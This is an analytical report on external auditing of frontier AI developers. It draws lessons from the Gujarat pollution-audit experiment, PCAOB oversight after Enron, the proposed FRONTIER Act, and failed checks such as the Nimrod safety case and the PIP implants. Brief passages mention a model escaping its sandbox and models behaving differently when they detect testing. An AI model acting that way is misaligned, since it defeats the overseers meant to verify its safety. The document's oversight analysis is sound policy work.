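Anthropic has compared its programme, which gives six independent researchers employee-level access, to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

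The difference in legal position is at least as important. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can compel the bank to act, whereas METR evaluates AI developers by invitation. METR may serve the public better in one respect, though, because it publishes reports, while bank examiners normally report to their regulator in confidence.

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the January intrusion illustrates Krell's worry about volume. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 660 years to read them all. Evaluators therefore have to use AI for much of the reading. METR's team did this at OpenAI in August and acknowledged that its AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reported. For the research assessment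 at Anthropic, METR used free tokens from the company, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Presumably, Anthropic's models helped analyse Anthropic's data, and they could share the blind spots of the models under study.

A small team can do a lot with a narrow question. The research assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, included around fifteen staff interviews, and led to METR's clearest disagreement with Anthropic so far. Six people could probably investigate several questions of that size in a year, but they couldn't vouch for the whole company.

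### Welcome guests

The best argument for embedding is that outsiders don't know what to ask for. An evaluator who relies on requested documents will miss anything they didn't request, while one inside the company may come across it in a meeting or hear about it from an engineer. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". The prospect of an outside reader can also help before the reader arrives, as it did with the January intrusion.

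The same closeness can make an evaluator less willing to criticise. METR's researchers now have desks and laptops at Anthropic, and some evaluators and developers in this small field already have personal ties. Banking supervisors rotate their staff to reduce this risk, but AI has few qualified people to rotate.

It isn't clear who could end either programme early, or on what grounds. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary. Since the evaluators depend on the companies' systems, either company could presumably shut them out within a day. Doing so would embarrass either company, particularly Anthropic after such a public welcome, which gives METR some protection.

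A developer could also let an engagement lapse, which would draw less attention. Apollo's engagement with OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow those six weeks with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will write its first report before it knows whether OpenAI will go ahead with the second assessment.

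## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of about half the plants in a large sample, and left the rest under the old rules. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors under the new rules filed far fewer false reports and that the plants they audited polluted less. The rules now on offer for AI audits mostly resemble Gujarat's old system.

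### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced third-party environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The court tried to limit conflicts of interest by requiring audit teams to be recertified every two years, barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

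These safeguards did little. Plants that reported paying for an audit under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Before the study, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

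The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
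- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates (roughly, soot and dust), those auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

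The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. These firms could evidently have done accurate work under the old system too. Likewise, an AI evaluator's good record when working at developers' invitation may be a poor guide to how it would behave if it had to compete for their business.

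The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of that difference, which shrinks to about 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an honest report.

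The plants had reason to take the regulator seriously, because it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. More honest audits would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would fail alone. An auditor could accept a higher flat fee and still skip the measurements. Back-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

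There is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect of their own. When they began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old one. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the same time could explain part of the rise. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked by themselves. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately even at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they suspected that the checks were spreading.

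Random assignment and central payment could work in much the same way for AI audits if there are enough auditors. Back-checks would suit the testing part of an audit, and might be more reliable than in Gujarat, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

The adequacy of a safety case is harder to back-check. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether its assumptions are reasonable, and no repeat measurement can settle who was right. Bonuses for accuracy would reward what a second team could measure again, so the auditor might neglect the judgements that matter most, much as schools neglect what league tables don't measure. A flat fee seems safer for assessing adequacy.

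### Enron and the audit supervisor

The United States tried a different remedy for its financial auditors. It let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, but appointed a supervisor to oversee them.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts in outside partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and practically ceased to exist.

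Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, although the company still pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had testified that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

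The act also replaced the profession's system of peer review with a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most of the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors check a selection of each firm's audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. This differs from a back-check, because an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer.

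Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors believed company accounts more once auditors were being inspected. They measured how far share prices moved when a company announced unexpectedly high or low earnings, since investors who doubt a company's figures should react less to them. After inspections began, the reaction to a surprise of a given size grew by almost 20 per cent, so news that used to move a share price by 5 per cent would move it by nearly 6.

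Investors might have regained confidence anyway, because much else changed after Enron. Gipper and colleagues therefore compared American companies with foreign companies that traded on American exchanges but whose auditors the board wasn't yet inspecting. They also compared clients of small audit firms, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. Both comparisons showed an increase. The increase wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where a recovery from the scandal should have been strongest. The study later appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* as *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.

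This is good evidence that supervision can make audited claims more credible to people who lose money when the claims are wrong, but weaker evidence that the audits improved. Two of the three researchers had ties to the board, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser. In an earlier version of the paper, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) cautioned that they had not shown that the benefits of inspection exceeded its costs.

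### When the failure rate falls

The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), this deficiency rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. These rates don't apply to all audits because the board chooses which ones to inspect largely by risk, as Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) notes.

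*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) treats the drop to 8 per cent as suspicious. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate for the four firms together would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5, and the post puts the odds of the last fall happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

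In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, and cut its budget, by 9 per cent according to Canadian Accountant. In 2025 the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

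Audit firms can also contest draft findings in private, first with the board and then with the SEC. The CLS Blue Sky post suggests that some did so successfully, though it describes this as speculation about a secret process. Part of its evidence is that the latest four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date.

Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* replies that the new board members took office in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. They are therefore unlikely to have softened the inspections themselves, but they could still have removed findings from the final reports, which are dated between May and July 2026. But BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent, so the board was not lenient with every firm. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents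 the audit profession, thinks the falling rates show that firms are fixing problems found in earlier inspections.

Outsiders can't tell whether better audits or weaker inspections lowered the failure rate, because the records that could show this are confidential by law. The public would have the same problem with any supervisor of AI auditors that published only a failure rate. The supervisor could avoid this by also publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, or by letting a second body inspect some of the same audits.

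### Who pays for AI evaluators?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. It has also used free tokens from Anthropic, which are worth money to an organisation that analyses large amounts of data. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is closer to an ordinary contract.

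A nonprofit that refuses developers' money needs other funding. Donations can support a few investigations a year, but they are an unreliable way to fund audits of every large developer indefinitely, and donors have their own preferences.

Under a levy, developers would pay, but none could withhold money from an auditor it disliked. The PCAOB is already funded in roughly this way, through "support fees" that public companies and brokers must pay. Its revenue grew to $376.1 million in one recent year, and most of the growth came from these fees, according to Accounting Today.

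AI developers could easily afford a levy. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most thorough kind, and a developer spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the spending threshold for the strictest duties in a bill now before Congress. The audit would cost about 0.15 per cent of the developer's annual AI spending. But if the developer still chose its auditor, the levy would leave much of the original problem in place, because auditors would still compete to please the developer.

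### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require both a compliance review and an adequacy review. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September.

Its compliance audits would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed that framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

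The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need continuing review by an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally, and would report at least every six months. The developer would again choose its assessor, but only from those with a license.

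| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The developer | Presumably the developer; the department would write the conflict-of-interest rules |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
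| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| What can follow a bad result | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

Some of these terms go well beyond what evaluators have now. An adequacy assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad one. The government could see the unredacted version and review redactions that federal or participating state officials thought too broad. It could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which is the bill's closest equivalent to a back-check. But the bill doesn't require routine, random back-checks like those in Gujarat, where auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked again.

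The developer's freedom to choose is a more serious weakness. Gujarat's old system also had certification, limits on how long an auditor could work for the same client and a threat to strike off dishonest auditors, but most of its audits were still unreliable. Under the bill, an assessor known for leniency could still attract more clients, and a developer could sound out several before hiring one. The bill's extra scrutiny may reduce this problem. The small number of developers may also help, because a regulator can watch five audits much more closely than several hundred. It would be simpler for the Commerce Department to assign the assessors.

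The bill's definition of "acceptable" also leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The developer must reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of both. An assessor who expects AI to cure most diseases could pass a model with a high chance of causing disaster, while a more sceptical assessor would reject it given the same evidence. If developers can choose between the two, they are likely to choose the first.

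An unfavorable adequacy report wouldn't automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it had responded or planned to respond, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. Under the bill, later regulations would specify when corrections become compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

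An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small nonprofits probably couldn't get insurance without some protection of this kind. However, an assessor that was merely careless would risk little more than its licence, which it would lose only if someone discovered the carelessness.

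### States, Europe and the White House

The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on developers, according to BillTrack50. California legislators had already proposed two different approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, and the legal protection was the incentive to seek it. Developers would have had an obvious reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general's supervision of the certifiers would have been crucial.

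As introduced in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. A register would help people learn about the auditors they rely on, but developers could still choose whichever registered auditor they preferred.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies mainly on testing by outside evaluators whom the developer appoints. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to another already known to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators test particular models, a narrower task than judging whether a whole safety case is adequate. The developer publishes a summary of its own safety report if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps developers meet are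 binding, and the European Commission can fine developers that breach them.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord has no legal force, so a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would face embarrassment at most.

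### Government review and the shortage of auditors

Government could also do the reviewing itself, as it already does for offshore oil in Britain. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy programme before deploying them. With government as the reviewer, a developer couldn't choose who reviewed it or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

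But government reviewers can fail too. Gujarat turned to private auditors because official inspections seemed not to work. Politicians can quickly change a supervisor's leadership and budget, as the recent history of the PCAOB shows. AI developers would have even more reason than accounting firms to lobby for a lenient supervisor. A government agency would also have to compete with developers for the same few experts, usually while offering much lower pay.

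Combining private auditors with government supervision looks better than relying on either alone. Government would license the auditors, assign them to developers and collect the levy that pays them, and a separate body would recheck their tests. This is close to the Gujarat reform. Politicians would have less room to put pressure on any single audit than under direct government review, although they could still weaken the agency that assigns the auditors.

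The strongest practical objection to assigning auditors at random is that hardly anyone could audit an AI developer's safety case, and random assignment makes little difference if only two auditors can do the job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted work under the new system than the researchers could use. OpenAI's autumn programme had only four assessors, and one of them, METR, was also working at Anthropic.

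A shortage of auditors also makes the threat of punishment less believable. The collapse of Arthur Andersen left four giant accounting firms, whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the value of listed American companies, and a regulator would hesitate to close another. If there were only three qualified AI auditors, disqualifying one might leave some developers without an auditor.

The objection is less serious than it sounds, because there would be few developers to audit. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies". Five or six audit teams might be enough, and the bill would let an assessor hire specialists for work it couldn't do itself. A levy that guaranteed several years of work would give new teams a reason to form.

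The bill also calls for an annual official report on how many licensed assessors exist and how independent they are. But the largest developers would not have to undergo an adequacy assessment until at least one year after the Commerce Department first licensed an assessor with room for a client, and they would never have to if no assessor qualified.

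## How do audits fail when the paperwork is in order?

An independent, honest and well-paid auditor can still approve something dangerous, because the documents it checks may not match what people are doing. Michael Power, a sociologist and accounting professor, thinks this happens often, and that audits reassure the public without giving it much information. His theory is hard to test, but three failures show how paperwork and practice can differ: the safety case for a British military aircraft, the certification of a French company's breast implants and New York City's law on hiring software.

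### Power's argument

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. A large organisation does too much for an outsider to watch, so the auditor examines the organisation's own system of controls instead. In a hospital, for example, the auditor might look for a procedure that tells nurses to count the drugs in the cupboard and a sheet showing that they signed, rather than count the drugs.

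The hospital then has a reason to make itself easy to audit. It may set up an office that produces excellent records while the wards carry on as before, or it may change how nurses work to produce better records, even if patients get less attention. In both cases, the auditor can report that the controls meet the standard. This reassures the public, but they learn little about whether patients get the right drugs. If a scandal follows, people tend to demand more audits.

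An AI developer could make itself auditable in the same way, by keeping a register with a named owner for every risk, minutes of every safety meeting and a signed approval for every training run. An auditor could verify all these records without finding out whether the model can escape from its sandbox.

*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) attacks the 1994 essay in which Power set out the argument. Maltby complains that he never defines an audit. Power thought that how people used the idea mattered more than what audits really were, which allows almost anything called an audit to count as evidence. Maltby mocks this with the example of a personal trainer who offers to audit a client's muscles.

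She also gives examples of audits that seem to have been informative. Small shareholders in the cotton mills of Victorian Oldham had fellow shareholders audit the accounts and relied heavily on the results, which local newspapers printed. In 1997, an audit that Nike commissioned and paid for revealed lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam.

Maltby's most serious objection is that Power's theory is hard to test. Under the theory, audits that find nothing give false comfort, and people who ask for better audits are anxious and dependent on them. Power wrote in 2003 that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of audits' negative consequences, but anyone who collects only failures can't learn how often audits succeed. Maltby cites a study of public management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically. They called the audit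 explosion thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had picked cases because they showed the result the theory predicted.

Maltby ends by calling the complaints of audited professionals "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Some of them may resent being held accountable, but their complaints can still be right.

Power has accepted some of the criticism. In *The audit society* (Power, 2000), he agreed that many of his claims needed more evidence, especially from outside Britain. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) allows that auditing can also add value. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) returns to three weaknesses that critics had raised: his focus on Britain, his choice of cases and his lack of a theory of how organisations become so auditable.

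The Gujarat experiment is a better test of part of the theory, because the researchers measured the pollution themselves. The old audits provided reassurance but little information, much as Power would predict. Some of the same firms did better under the new rules, though, so whether an audit is an empty ritual seems to depend on its design. The aircraft, the implants and the hiring law are well known partly because the checks on them failed, so they can't show how often audits fail, only which parts of the design let the fault through.

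### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a hot-air duct. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, was meant to find dangers like this one.

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of its safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had been part of the ministry until 2001, was the independent adviser. According to the finished case, the aircraft's hazards had been identified and dealt with, and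 it was acceptably safe to fly.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and didn't make this clear when it handed over the work in 2004. The ministry's team later rated one of these hazards "tolerable", and it probably caused the fire that destroyed XV230.

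Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed, which is an example of the confirmation bias Leveson objects to. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

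QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes. Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial handover meeting, and had not read BAE's reports or otherwise checked the work. QinetiQ still supported signing off the work. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about fuel systems could have counted the open hazards and seen that BAE hadn't finished.

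The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (UK MAA, 2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator that the review led to. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed the creation of an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of "duty holders", who are personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft.

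He also wanted shorter and more practical safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles, which are that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who run the aircraft should write the case themselves, rather than contract it out and file the result. Anthropic expects AI safety cases to run to hundreds of pages, which may make it hard to meet several of these principles.

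One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have helped a little against confirmation bias.

### The PIP breast implants

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, to audit its quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). TÜV also examined the implant's design documents.

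For years PIP used industrial silicone in place of the medical silicone its certificate covered, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

The business records alone might have exposed the fraud. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of approved silicone and would struggle to explain invoices for only 10. Accounting for an AI developer's computing power works on the same principle.

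The French authorities discovered the substitution in 2010. PIP went out of business, and a French court convicted its founder and several managers of fraud. Women who wanted compensation had to seek it from others. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000 after having her implants removed.

According to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017), a court in Frankenthal decided in 2013 that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required. The Court of Justice replied in February 2017 that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could sue (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

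The court also held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. This seems fair to an auditor who has been deceived, but it also gives auditors an incentive to look at very little, because they are then unlikely to find evidence that would oblige them to investigate further.

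Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017. In France, where six distributors and 1,700 women had sued TÜV, the company won on appeal in 2015. France's highest court set that judgment aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent. The German courts therefore accepted the same eight visits that the Paris court eventually judged inadequate, and the Paris ruling came more than a decade after the fraud was exposed.

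### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use such software to screen candidates have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial and gender group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum. The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*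 (2024) points out.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell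 whether the rest were breaking the law or exempt from it. Law360 nevertheless reported the study as finding that most of the city's employers had opted out of complying.

The published audits looked good, with all but nine of their 386 impact ratios at 0.8 or higher. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools on the market fall below that level, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. An employer can have a sensible legal reason to hide a bad result, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

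The city's enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a consultancy that sells bias audits, Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

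The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't very reassuring because its complaint line didn't work. It accepted most of the recommendations, including better reviews of published audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 possible violations the comptroller had found, so nobody knows how many were real. All 32 companies had published an audit, and the department had no similar review of employers that published nothing.

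### Why auditors find paperwork faults

Research on workplace safety suggests that auditors also miss serious problems in routine work. Ben Hutchinson found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort, according to a summary by Peter Bateman of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*. The faults these audits find tend to be in the paperwork, such as an out-of-date procedure or a missing signature.

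It is much harder for an auditor to prove that a signed procedure is dangerous than to prove that a signature is missing. Managers will probably dispute the first finding, but they can quickly fix the second. An auditor who has three days on site and must produce a list of findings can easily fill it with missing signatures. Some of these matter, because a missing inspection record may mean that nobody did the inspection. But once all the forms are corrected, managers can easily believe the site has become safer, even if its dangerous procedures haven't changed.

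An auditor of an AI safety case could likewise report that four of the 300 test logs lacked a date but never ask whether the practice networks resembled real ones.

### What would have exposed the faults?

The failures had different causes, so they needed different remedies.

| How the check failed | Where it happened | What would probably have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | TÜV audited PIP's quality system and design documents but had no general duty to test implants | Laboratory tests of implants taken from clinics |
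| Announced visits | PIP knew when TÜV was coming | Visits without warning |
| Reliance on the audited firm's documents | TÜV trusted the records that PIP chose to show it | Suppliers' invoices, compared with the number of implants sold |
| No duty to look further | TÜV had to investigate only if it came across evidence of a problem; New York's department mostly waited for complaints | Random checks, with or without a complaint |
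| Discretion over whether the rule applies | New York employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their software | A compulsory declaration from every large employer of what software it uses and why any of it is exempt |
| The checker didn't do the work | QinetiQ didn't read BAE's reports | A second reviewer, who rechecks a sample and asks what the first one read |

None of these remedies would have worked in every case. Surprise visits to BAE's offices would not have helped with the Nimrod, because the evidence was already in reports that QinetiQ could have read. A second reviewer who shared the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway might also have approved the case. With PIP, testing the implants was probably the most reliable check, since a fraudster can forge invoices or hide barrels but can't easily change an implant that is already in a clinic. European Union rules adopted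 in 2017 require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

AI auditors could copy several of these checks. An auditor could test a model through an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know about, to see whether the public gets the same model that the auditor examined. The auditor could choose a past date and ask for all the logs from that day, which would be harder to prepare for than a scheduled visit. It could also get records of computing power from the company that owns the data centre instead of from the developer.

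A duty to investigate further is hard to write into a contract, because auditors who had to pursue every doubt might never finish, and few firms would accept the liability. A contract could instead list events that require more investigation, such as a missing log, an employee's warning or a model that behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested. The auditor would then have no excuse for ignoring those events, but could still miss a danger not on the list.

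New York's problem may be the easiest to repeat in AI regulation. Under the European Union's code of practice, for example, the developer will usually be the first to judge whether its model is similar enough to a safe one to skip outside evaluation. A regulator could require each developer to list every model above a certain size, including those it uses only internally, and to justify each exemption. The list would also need to cover unfinished models, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face.

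## How was the revalidation of doctors evaluated, and what was found?

Since December 2012, doctors in the United Kingdom have had to go through revalidation, a periodic check that they are up to date and fit to practise, to keep their licence. They have much less room to exempt themselves than New York's employers, who decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates the profession, and the Department of Health both commissioned research on the scheme. The researchers found that most doctors now had an annual appraisal, but they couldn't establish that patients were safer, and they collected almost no evidence on whether patients trusted doctors more.

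### Appraisals, a recommendation and a decision

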